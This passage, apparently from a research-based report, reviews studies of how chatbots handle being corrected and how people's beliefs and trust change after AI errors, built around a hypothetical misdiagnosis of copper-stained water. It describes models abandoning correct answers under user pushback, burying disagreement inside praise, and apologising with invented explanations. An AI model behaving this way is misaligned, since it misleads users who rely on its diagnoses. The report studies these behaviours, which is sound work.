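The scoring counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer, even if the model mentioned that answer only to reject it. When another model checked Mistral's replies for this, Mistral's figure fell from 72% to 55%. The last column still differs greatly from the others.

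Starting a fresh chat probably looks less useful here than it would be in ordinary use. Tran had the models choose the most likely continuation at every step, so asking the same question in a new chat was almost certain to produce the same answer. Consumer chatbots usually include some randomness, so asking twice and comparing the answers, a safeguard Kalai and colleagues tried, could catch some errors. The request to answer again also included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. A plain "Again, briefly" corrected slightly more errors on the first set, 4 of 81, but also replaced 12 right answers with wrong ones.

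An admission of ignorance can be honest and still give the user little information. When offered the chance to abstain, Qwen2.5 (7B) did so on 94% of the questions in the first set that it had twice got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had twice got right. Abstaining was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when its answer was wrong, which makes it weak evidence against the answer. A user who tested the water as a result would still be better off.

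Fresh conversations worked much better in the University of Arizona study. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's own account of the research, that four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second opportunity. Those errors probably came from the pressure of the conversation. A model that normally rejects a five-sided square can do so again once the 50 repetitions are gone. Tran's models gave their wrong answers before anyone pressured them, so starting a new conversation didn't remove the cause. The original diagnosis of the well fitting is the same kind of error as those in Tran's study, while a chatbot that the family had argued into blaming the shower valve might well correct itself in a new chat.

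### Repairs that need the answer

Tran's successful repairs require the user to know the answer already, so they are of limited help to someone asking for a diagnosis. Tran therefore also tested whether evidence could correct the errors, by giving four models a single sentence from documents about each question. The best available sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the surviving errors, compared with 2% to 12% for the best sentence without it.

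Sentences that did not contain the answer also made the models less accurate. Tran inserted them after answers the models had twice got right, and accuracy fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model. A homeowner who pastes in a loosely related web page could lead the chatbot to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

A laboratory report is a different kind of evidence. It might show much more copper in the first-draw bottle than in the flushed one without mentioning the pipes, and a good model could reason from that to the right cause. Tran tested short English questions, mostly trivia, and did not ask the models to reason step by step about the errors that remained. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the largest had 32 billion, and none was a commercial chatbot. The results are good evidence that telling a small model "you're wrong" gives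 it nothing it can use to correct itself, but they don't show that a current chatbot would fail to use a test result.

Memory features can carry a correction into later chats. They save text from a user's past conversations and add some of it to new ones, so the chatbot might have the family's complaint when they next ask about the sink. The model's parameters still don't change, so the correction doesn't help the neighbour. A saved note that the house has acidic water would help with the family's next question, but a note that it has a bad well fitting would preserve the mistake. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that memory lets themes recur and develop across sessions, and longer histories make models more likely to adopt the user's framing and agree with them. A chatbot that remembers a correction could therefore be less likely to object when the family's next theory is wrong.

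### Confidence that moves in several directions

The family might hope that a challenge would at least make the chatbot sound less sure of a wrong answer. Tran followed four measures of confidence through the same conversations with Qwen2.5 (7B):

- the confidence the model stated
- the probability it gave to the wording of its own answer
- a reading of its inner state, which Tran had fitted to predict whether its first answers were right
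- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true

The table shows the average change in each after the user's second message, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the user did | Stated confidence | Probability of the wording | Inner-state reading | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreed with the model | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
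| Objected and gave a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objected and gave the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence, the only one of the four that an ordinary user can see, fell whatever the user did. It fell even when the user agreed with the model, or when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose to 84.5%. A chatbot like this might sound less confident after any second message, so the family couldn't tell from its tone whether the new diagnosis was better.

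The inner-state reading was a reasonable guide to whether the model's first answers were right, but it became less reliable after the user replied. When the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked again, the reading rose by 0.38 on average, even though the answer was still wrong. This result held on new questions for Qwen2.5 (7B) and, less strongly, for Llama 3 (8B), but not for the other four models Tran checked. The probability of "true" was the steadiest measure. After a user had argued for a wrong answer, its AUC was still 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence and about 0.64 for the other two measures.

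Unlike many of the models in the earlier calibration experiments, this one was underconfident. At the start of the conversations in which the user argued for a wrong answer, its stated confidence averaged 28%, but it was right 59% of the time. The exact pattern in the table was found in only one model. In others, the measures moved differently but still disagreed with one another. Researchers who each track a different measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a challenge makes a model more or less confident.

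### Disagreement that readers miss

When the user is wrong, the chatbot should defend its answer, but this doesn't help if the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, word their disagreement. The researchers turned benchmark questions into false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, they asked the model directly whether a statement was true. In others, they included the false statement in a student's request for search terms on the topic or a professor's request for academic papers.

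The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to these indirect requests. Usually, fewer than half of the responses that pushed back called the statement false or incorrect outright. The rest used softer phrases, such as saying the statement "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all the responses to these requests, 29.4% mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. Most models tended to put the affirmation first. The responses averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained any disagreement.

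The researchers then tested whether readers understood from the responses that the statements were false. They recruited 300 people online, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of response: explicit refutation, indirect disagreement, affirmation followed by indirect disagreement, or affirmation alone. Each person read five responses to false statements and rated each statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading the response. Participants were told the task was to pick out good search terms.

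Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the statements. The table shows how often participants rated a false statement as somewhat or very inaccurate after reading.

| Language | Indirect disagreement | Explicit refutation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% | 18.0 points |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% | 15.2 points |

Even after an explicit refutation, people rated the false statement as inaccurate less than half the time. The pattern differed among Chinese speakers, whose belief fell significantly only after responses that first affirmed the statement and then disagreed indirectly.

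Each of the four conditions had only about 25 people per language, and each language had its own five statements. The odd result for Chinese could therefore come from the statements or the sample rather than from how Chinese speakers read disagreement. Participants were also looking for search terms, which drew their attention away from accuracy. Someone who has just told a chatbot that its diagnosis is wrong will probably look for a yes or no in its reply. But if the family had asked where to buy another well fitting, they could easily have missed a correction in the middle of a long list of suppliers.

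The researchers also tried starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute". This made the models push back more often against false statements, though in some cases they also objected more to true ones.

### Apologies and admissions

A chatbot can apologise without having found the right cause, but people still respond to how it apologises. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab and Richards, 2025) showed participants pairs of routine, empathetic or explanatory chatbot apologies. Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathetic ones after a biased answer and had no clear preference after an invented one. The experiment measured which apologies people liked, and an explanation they like may still be false. When a chatbot says it "overlooked the pH of the water", it is generating more text, and the family can't check that explanation against what happened inside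 the model.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, come closer to testing whether trust recovers. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants saw a correction from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or on a web page. All three reduced belief in the myth about equally. Participants then rated Drew on a scale from 1 to 7.

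| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The advantage of self-correction was about 0.6 standard deviations on both ratings, a medium-sized effect. Some participants said they took the correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it had reinforced their trust in Drew's information.

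Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, but their design can't quite show that, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to an error-free version. Drew might have lost some trust in every group, but less when it corrected itself. The reported statistics also imply that these ratings cover only 102 of the 120 participants. The study asked participants what they thought of Drew but didn't give them further advice to accept or reject.

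Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after several violations. In other work, people ended up trusting a robot more than they had at the start because it had demonstrably improved. The chatbot in the plumbing case can't improve between messages unless the family gives it new information.

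There is less evidence about a plain "I don't know". *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which blunt refusals lowered users' satisfaction, which may tempt developers to make chatbots offer another cause instead. Admitting uncertainty and suggesting a next step, such as the two-bottle test, might lower satisfaction less, because the family would still have something to do.

Unlike most apologies, Drew's correction was also unprompted and true. The family's chatbot would apologise only after they complained, and could then wrongly blame the shower valve. If they took the apology as a sign of honesty and competence, as people took Drew's, they might trust this second diagnosis more than they should.

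## Why a corrected diagnosis keeps shaping what people think

Suppose the family ignores the advice about the shower valve and sends two bottles of water to a laboratory. The first-draw sample contains far more copper than the flushed one, and the laboratory explains that acidic water is dissolving the household pipes. The family would presumably now say the pipes caused the stains. But for weeks they believed something was wrong at the well, and this could still affect how they think about the next problem. If a neighbour's sink turns blue-green, they might suggest checking the fitting.

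A retracted claim keeps shaping people's reasoning even though they remember the retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Most of the evidence comes from studies using invented news reports in which human sources make and then retract a false claim. Very few experiments have measured what people believe after a chatbot's answer is corrected, so applying the effect to a chatbot's diagnosis is mostly inference.

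### A fire in a stationery warehouse

The classic experiments use a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse, published by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave versions of it to 81 students at the University of Michigan as a series of short messages from the investigation. An early message attributed the fire to a short circuit in a closet's wiring. Most participants then read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages described thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

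Some participants later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. In the next message, some of them also read about a new possible cause, gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums that firefighters had found in the storage hall. A comparison group read about the rags and drums but never read that there was paint or gas in the closet.

Participants wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, while others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which version each person had read counted the answers that fitted each cause.

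| What participants read | Answers that fitted paint and gas | Answers that fitted arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The group that never read about the paint and gas still scored 2.10, partly because the coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness. Reading about the paint and gas without a correction added 2.22 answers. About 92% of that increase (2.04 answers) remained after the bare denial, but only about 23% (0.50) remained when the correction came with signs of arson. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 people and the comparison group had arson to blame, unlike the people who read the bare denial.

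Forgetting alone doesn't explain why participants kept relying on the corrected claim. Those who read only the denial were more likely to recall it than those who also read about the arson (95.2% compared with 75.0%), but they relied on the claim more.

Another of their experiments, with 61 students, tested whether mentioning paint and gas was enough to influence people. In one version, the manager of a shop across the street raised the alarm, and the shop sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most people who read this version (80%) remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas. The average was 3.88 for people who read that the materials were in the closet, and 3.40 for people who then read that the closet was empty. The materials mainly influenced people's reasoning when the story offered them as a cause, and a diagnosis always offers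 a cause.

### Why a replacement cause helps

Johnson and Seifert propose that people connect the events in a story into a chain of causes. When a correction removes one link, the explosions and oily smoke no longer have an explanation, so people fall back on the paint and gas when they need one. Arson can replace the paint and gas as the explanation.

In the plumbing case, telling the family only that "it isn't the fitting" would leave their blue-green stains unexplained. "Acidic water is dissolving your pipes" would explain the stains, why the new fitting didn't stop them, and why the first glass of the morning contains the most copper. A replacement diagnosis has to fit the facts about as well as the original did. A vague "it could be your plumbing" might leave much unexplained.

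A clean water sample from the well head would be strong evidence against the fitting. But if the family doesn't know that house pipes can also release copper, the result works like the bare denial in the story, because it leaves them with no other explanation. Someone who knows both possible causes can infer from the same result that the pipes are the likely source.

A false replacement explanation might displace a wrong diagnosis as well as a true one would. In the experiment, the arson and the paint were both invented, and readers accepted arson in place of the paint because it explained the fire. If the chatbot apologises and wrongly blames the shower valve, the family may easily stop blaming the fitting and blame the valve instead.

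People also keep mentioning the original cause after a correction gives them a replacement. Johnson and Seifert counted direct mentions of the paint and gas that participants didn't contradict. These averaged 3.71 after the bare denial, 3.25 after the correction with arson, and 0.29 among people who had never read about the paint and gas. Some of these mentions came from the memory test, where people were retelling the story, so not all of them indicate belief.

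How a story ends may also affect how much a retracted claim influences people. The British Psychological Society describes a study by Hamby and colleagues in which people read about a patient and a retracted claim involving citrus drinks. The claim influenced readers less when the patient did not get better. The researchers suggest that people try harder to understand the causes of bad outcomes because this could help them avoid one. If so, the return of the stains might make the family more willing to give up the wrong explanation.

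### Forgetting the correction, or doubting it

The gap in the causal story is only one possible explanation. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reviews the evidence for it alongside a rival explanation based on memory. In that explanation, people store both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. In support of this, the effect is stronger when the original claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well.

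The high recall of the correction in the warehouse experiments is some evidence against this account but doesn't refute it. A person can recall the correction when asked and still not think of it while explaining an explosion. Similarly, the family might describe the laboratory report accurately and still tell the neighbour to check the fitting.

People may also remember a correction but not fully believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky argue in *Failure to accept retractions* that this contributes to the effect. In the warehouse story, some doubt would be reasonable. Suppose that after reading both messages, a reader thinks the closet is nine times as likely to have been empty as to have held paint and gas. If the explosions and oily smoke are nine times as likely with paint and gas as without them, the odds become even. This reader has understood and remembered the correction, but still has good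 reason to mention the paint.

If there were evidence of arson, gasoline could also explain the smoke and explosions, so they would no longer favour the paint by much, and the odds would return towards 9 to 1 that the closet was empty. A replacement cause should therefore help a correction work whether people are filling a gap or weighing the evidence, and the warehouse results alone can't show which they are doing.

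Hey and colleagues tried to separate the gap account from the memory account by varying when people learned how credible the sources were. They had 435 people read a story in which a waterworks shut down because of dead fish. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned this just before reading what the source said, and others learned it afterwards, but well before the final test.

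When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser made the accusation persist more and a credible corrector made it persist less, by about the same amount. When they found out afterwards, credibility had no detectable effect. If people judged the accusation by recalling both statements and their sources at the final test, the late information should have made some difference. Hey and colleagues conclude that people build an understanding of the event as they read, that a retraction only partly revises it, and that people base later judgements on the result. Participants who still relied more on the accusation just after the retraction also tended to agree with it more at the end (a correlation of 0.57).

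This is good evidence that credibility matters most while people are taking in a claim, but weaker evidence about why the effect exists. The experiment used only one story, and participants who got the late information may have forgotten it. They had also already given their view of the event and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. Even among people who knew the sources in advance, the corrector's credibility had some influence that their earlier answers didn't account for. The explanations can also all be partly right, and Hey and colleagues say the two they compared are compatible.

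If the finding carries over to chatbots, a family that reads about chatbot errors after accepting the diagnosis may not reconsider it. People who didn't yet know who had made the accusation believed it about as much as people who thought it came from a credible journalist, so a user who knows nothing about a chatbot's record might also trust it by default.

Doubt about the corrector may also explain why the tractor owner rejected his mechanic's photos of the wrecked engine. The mechanic stood to earn money from the repair, while the chatbot did not. A laboratory that sells neither pipes nor fittings doesn't give people this reason to doubt it.

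### When the evidence turns out to be invented

The laboratory report shows that the diagnosis is wrong. The family might instead learn only that the chatbot had no good basis for it, for instance by asking again in a new chat and getting a different cause. This removes the evidence that the fitting is at fault without showing that it is sound, so the family should go back to what they thought about the fitting before they asked.

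People can keep believing something after they learn that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments that showed this, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them that they had done well or badly. The researchers had chosen the scores at random in advance, and afterwards they explained this thoroughly. The students understood, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

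In the second experiment, other students watched the task and overheard the explanation. They also kept much of their first impression of the person they had watched, so the effect didn't depend on personal pride. However, Ross and colleagues report that when they also described belief perseverance, students' false beliefs about their own ability generally disappeared.

One explanation is that people draw further conclusions from the false information and then fail to revise them. A student who believes she did well may remember other times when she read people accurately, and those memories remain after she learns the score was invented. The family may have noticed since the diagnosis that the old fitting looked green, or that the stains appeared soon after someone serviced the pump. These observations don't depend on the chatbot, so they would still seem like evidence that the fitting was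 at fault even if the family learned the chatbot had been guessing.

Unrevised conclusions can't fully explain the effect, though. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) corrected some readers immediately, before they could draw many conclusions, and others later. Both groups made equally many inferences from the false information. If this also held for household advice, a family might still suspect the fitting even if the chatbot withdrew its diagnosis in the next message. But living with a diagnosis for weeks might have an effect that this experiment couldn't detect, because the delay within its booklet was much shorter.

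### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

The most relevant experiments with AI are about diagnosis, although the disease and the AI were both fictitious. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of "tissue samples" made up of dark and light cells. Participants first learned a simple rule for classifying the samples and practised until they could apply it. For half of them, a sample with more dark cells was positive for the disease and one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the reverse.

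Some participants then saw a recommendation from the supposed AI with each sample. The recommendations were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In two of the experiments, with 199 and 197 participants, the recommendations stopped or began partway through. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | Errors in the first part | Errors in the second part |
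|---|---|---|
| AI help, then none | 35% | 18% |
| No help in either part | 6% | 5% |
| AI help, then none (later experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| No help, then AI help (later experiment) | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI continued to make its error after its help ended. In the earlier experiment, their error rate fell by about half but remained more than three times that of people who had never had help. In the later one, it hardly fell. Both experiments also included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the earlier experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of 5 such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for those who hadn't used it. In the later one, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

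Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have persisted because people took time to start paying attention to the samples again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI's answers. The later experiment fits a learned rule better, since the errors persisted over 40 samples without help. Even participants who had first practised alone, making almost no errors, began copying the AI's errors once it started helping them.

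The researchers withdrew the AI without telling participants which recommendations had been wrong, so the results do not demonstrate the continued influence effect. Many participants did notice errors (58% of the AI users in the earlier experiment and 80.7% of all participants in the later one), but people can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong without knowing that a particular answer was wrong. Participants also varied widely around the average, and some rarely copied the AI while others did so most of the time.

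The result is still troubling for household advice because, unlike the family, the participants could see the evidence and already knew the correct rule. If the chatbot had taught the family that blue-green stains mean a bad fitting, they could apply that rule at their next house without asking the chatbot again. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that, across several tasks, people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

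Warning people beforehand that the AI can be wrong reduces this carry-over. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from copying the AI and acquiring its bias. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a later experiment. But in a third experiment, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

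### A chatbot's false claim, corrected

The experiment by Sen and Lee, in which a chatbot called Drew stated a health myth, comes closest to a direct test because participants rated their belief in the myth before and after a correction. On a 7-point scale, belief fell by an average of 2.79 points when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when the expert chatbot did so, and 2.61 when a web page did. These are large drops, since a rating could fall by at most 6 points, and the differences between the three were well within what chance would produce.

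The corrections were much more thorough than "that was wrong". They involved restating the claim, asking participants for their reasoning, challenging it with evidence and inviting them to reflect. A one-line apology would probably do less to change a homeowner's mind.

People who had believed the myth more strongly also changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.50). This is less encouraging than it sounds, because someone who starts at 7 can drop further than someone who starts at 3, so some correlation would appear anyway.

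When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves tended to change their belief more, with a correlation of 0.38. With the other two sources, the correlation was close to zero. The difference between Drew and the expert chatbot was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) in groups of about 30 to 40 people, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, a friendly chatbot may be well placed to correct its own mistakes.

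The study can't show how much of the chatbot's influence remained. No group went without the myth, and many people believe that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron before any chatbot says so. Some of the remaining belief could therefore be older than the conversation. Sen and Lee also measured belief in the same session, when the correction was fresh, and asked about the claim directly. The warehouse experiments suggest that a direct question can miss a good deal. In Johnson and Seifert's study of 61 students, only 13.1% blamed the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, but nearly two-thirds mentioned them as a fact at least once. (These figures include people who never read a correction.)

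In an equivalent test, a chatbot would give some participants a wrong diagnosis, then correct it for part of that group. The other participants would get no wrong diagnosis. Some days later, the researchers would describe a similar fault in another house and ask participants what to check first.

### How much influence a correction leaves

Most people do update their beliefs when corrected. Psychologists once worried about a "backfire effect", in which corrections strengthen belief in a false claim. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes how early evidence for this effect came from people whose political views inclined them towards the claim. In much larger studies of thousands of people and dozens of polarised issues, Wood and Porter found that backfire was rare and that corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts.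 Backfire seems even less likely in the plumbing case, because few people have political views about copper pipes.

The same paper cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections reduce the effects of misinformation but don't eliminate them. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* likewise notes that people usually rely on a false claim less after a correction, but often still more than people who never saw the claim. In experiments of this type, a simple retraction typically halves the number of references to the false claim. The bare denial in the warehouse story reduced them by only 4%, an unusually small effect.

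Chatbots can also deliver corrections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)* found that talking with one made people believe false news claims less.

Retracted information doesn't affect every kind of judgement equally. In *Did he or didn't he?*, people read 27 statements about a man named John, and for some of them these included a damaging one, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Three experiments found mixed evidence that a damaging statement still affected people's impression of John after it was retracted. A diagnosis is more like the cause of the warehouse fire than a fact about John, so the effect may be fairly strong for household faults.

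The family, however, can get better evidence than the participants who read the warehouse story, who had only two conflicting messages and no way to test which was true. The family has a laboratory report, and if they treat the acidic water, they can see whether the stains come back.

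## How trust in the assistant changes after its errors are shown

Suppose the family's refrigerator stops cooling some months after the laboratory report. They now know the chatbot was wrong about the sink. They could still ask it about the refrigerator, and if it diagnoses a faulty fan, they could buy a new fan, look for other causes or call a repairer.

Experiments give mixed results on whether people keep relying on an adviser after seeing it make mistakes. In some, people keep following an adviser that has been wrong every time so far, while in others, a few visible errors make people reluctant to use a tool that would have done better than they did.

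### Four wrong answers in a row

The experiments closest to the family's situation come from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in text chats of up to five minutes.

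The adviser was a language model, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers counted the model as successful if the participant then chose its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 followed the same procedure with 128 undergraduates who never saw the correct answers. Both used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The table shows how often the adviser succeeded on the fifth question.

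| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 90% |
| Half correct | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

A bad record made the adviser less persuasive only when people received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Some of the 61% probably reflects chance. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the participant had felt very unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, on a scale where 0% is a pure guess, and the researchers estimate that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance. The inaccurate adviser's result was therefore about 21 points above chance. That difference is statistically significant, but the shift in participants' confidence towards the adviser's answer was only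 marginally significant.

Switching also reduced participants' accuracy only slightly. The researchers had arranged for about half of the original answers to the fifth question to be wrong, and accuracy across all three groups fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Participants did become warier over the earlier questions, where they were much more confident. When the inaccurate adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth.

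Even so, these participants had little reason to switch at all. Someone who concluded that the adviser was guessing would have had no reason to follow it, unless its argument was convincing in itself. Someone who concluded that it was always wrong could have used it as well as one that was always right, by picking the other of the two options. Few people would expect an adviser to be so reliably wrong, though, and four questions aren't many to learn from.

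### Answers people felt sure of

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not. They also made the adviser's task harder by choosing a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser always had to argue for a wrong answer. People would have switched by chance only about 2.8% of the time.

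Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that stated the supposedly correct answer without a reason. The table shows how often people gave up their own correct answer.

| | Conversation, adviser always right before | Conversation, adviser always wrong before | Hint, always right before | Hint, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
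| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

The results again depended on feedback. The inaccurate adviser's 21% was not significantly above chance, but the group had only about 50 people, so this doesn't show that the adviser had no influence. Without feedback, the inaccurate adviser did slightly better than the accurate one, but the difference could easily be chance.

Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers and hints changed 17%. A good record made hints more persuasive by about as much as it did conversations, at least on the main measure. This suggests people were mostly learning how often the source was right, and that chatting with it five times added little extra trust.

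Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high, and that people lose it when they see errors rather than gain it when they see successes. This fits the results for questions on which people were unsure. The adviser persuaded them about 90% of the time without feedback, so a good record could hardly raise that figure. The conclusion fits Experiment 3 less well, because the accurate adviser persuaded people 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without.

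Part of that gap may come from what participants learned about themselves. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each person was confidently wrong about two of them. Participants who received feedback and had an accurate adviser saw that two of their own confident answers were wrong, while the adviser got all four questions right. It was sensible for them to defer to the adviser at the next disagreement, but two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer by doing so.

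Participants without feedback resisted many of the adviser's errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But people who had heard four wrong answers were no less willing to follow it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable. If no laboratory had confirmed the family's doubts about the diagnosis of the well fitting, they might similarly have kept trusting the chatbot as much as before about the refrigerator.

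Across the first three experiments, participants who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. People who scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking, were somewhat harder to persuade.

### AI advisers and human ones

Experiment 4 compared an AI adviser with human ones. US adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone got feedback, and advisers had been right on either all or half of the first four questions. Participants were generally confident about the fifth question, and the adviser was right on it about half the time. The table shows the adviser's success on that question for the 263 people who received advice.

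| Adviser | Right on all four | Right on two of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. They also responded very differently to GPT-5 depending on whether its record was good or mixed, but for the human advisers that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

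These human advisers were members of the public rather than professionals like a plumber, and in 48% of cases they had to argue against their own answer. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who hears this from someone who turns out to be right may think that person was just lucky.

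The experiment also tested whether a good record could raise trust above its starting point. In the planned comparison, GPT-5's success rate went from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, which was not a significant rise. But the last question was harder for it, because only half of the answers it argued for were true, compared with about 80% on the first. A fairer but unplanned comparison shows a rise from 74% to 90%, though the result was only marginal with a different baseline. People can probably gain some trust in an AI adviser, but they already trust it a lot at the start.

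All four experiments were short and artificial. Participants had five conversations in a single session, averaging 1.2 minutes each in Experiment 1. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers measured their choices immediately. The researchers also instructed the advisers to defend false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives wrong answers by mistake and may drop them when a user objects. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one university. Experiment 4 used an older sample and a newer model, but every group received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students.

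### Forecasts that people stopped using

Older research found the opposite problem, that people give up too quickly on a computer that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with statistical forecasting models. In three, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

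Before making forecasts for money, some participants saw the model's forecasts for 10 or 15 earlier cases, each followed by the true result. Others saw how well they had done themselves, saw both sets of results, or saw neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own, or in one study, on the model's or another participant's.

The model was the better choice in every study. People's forecasts for the students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their forecasts for the airline passengers had almost twice as much. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This generally held even for people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster, although the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that made this comparison.

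Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares the ratings of people who had seen no earlier forecasts, only the model's, or only the human's.

| Study | Confidence in the model, none seen | Confidence in the model, its forecasts seen | Confidence in the human, none seen | Confidence in the human, their forecasts seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
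| 3a (airlines) | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b (airlines, repeated) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4 (students, another person's forecasts) | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

When the researchers combined all participants who had seen the model's forecasts, seeing them lowered confidence in the model in all four studies. Seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

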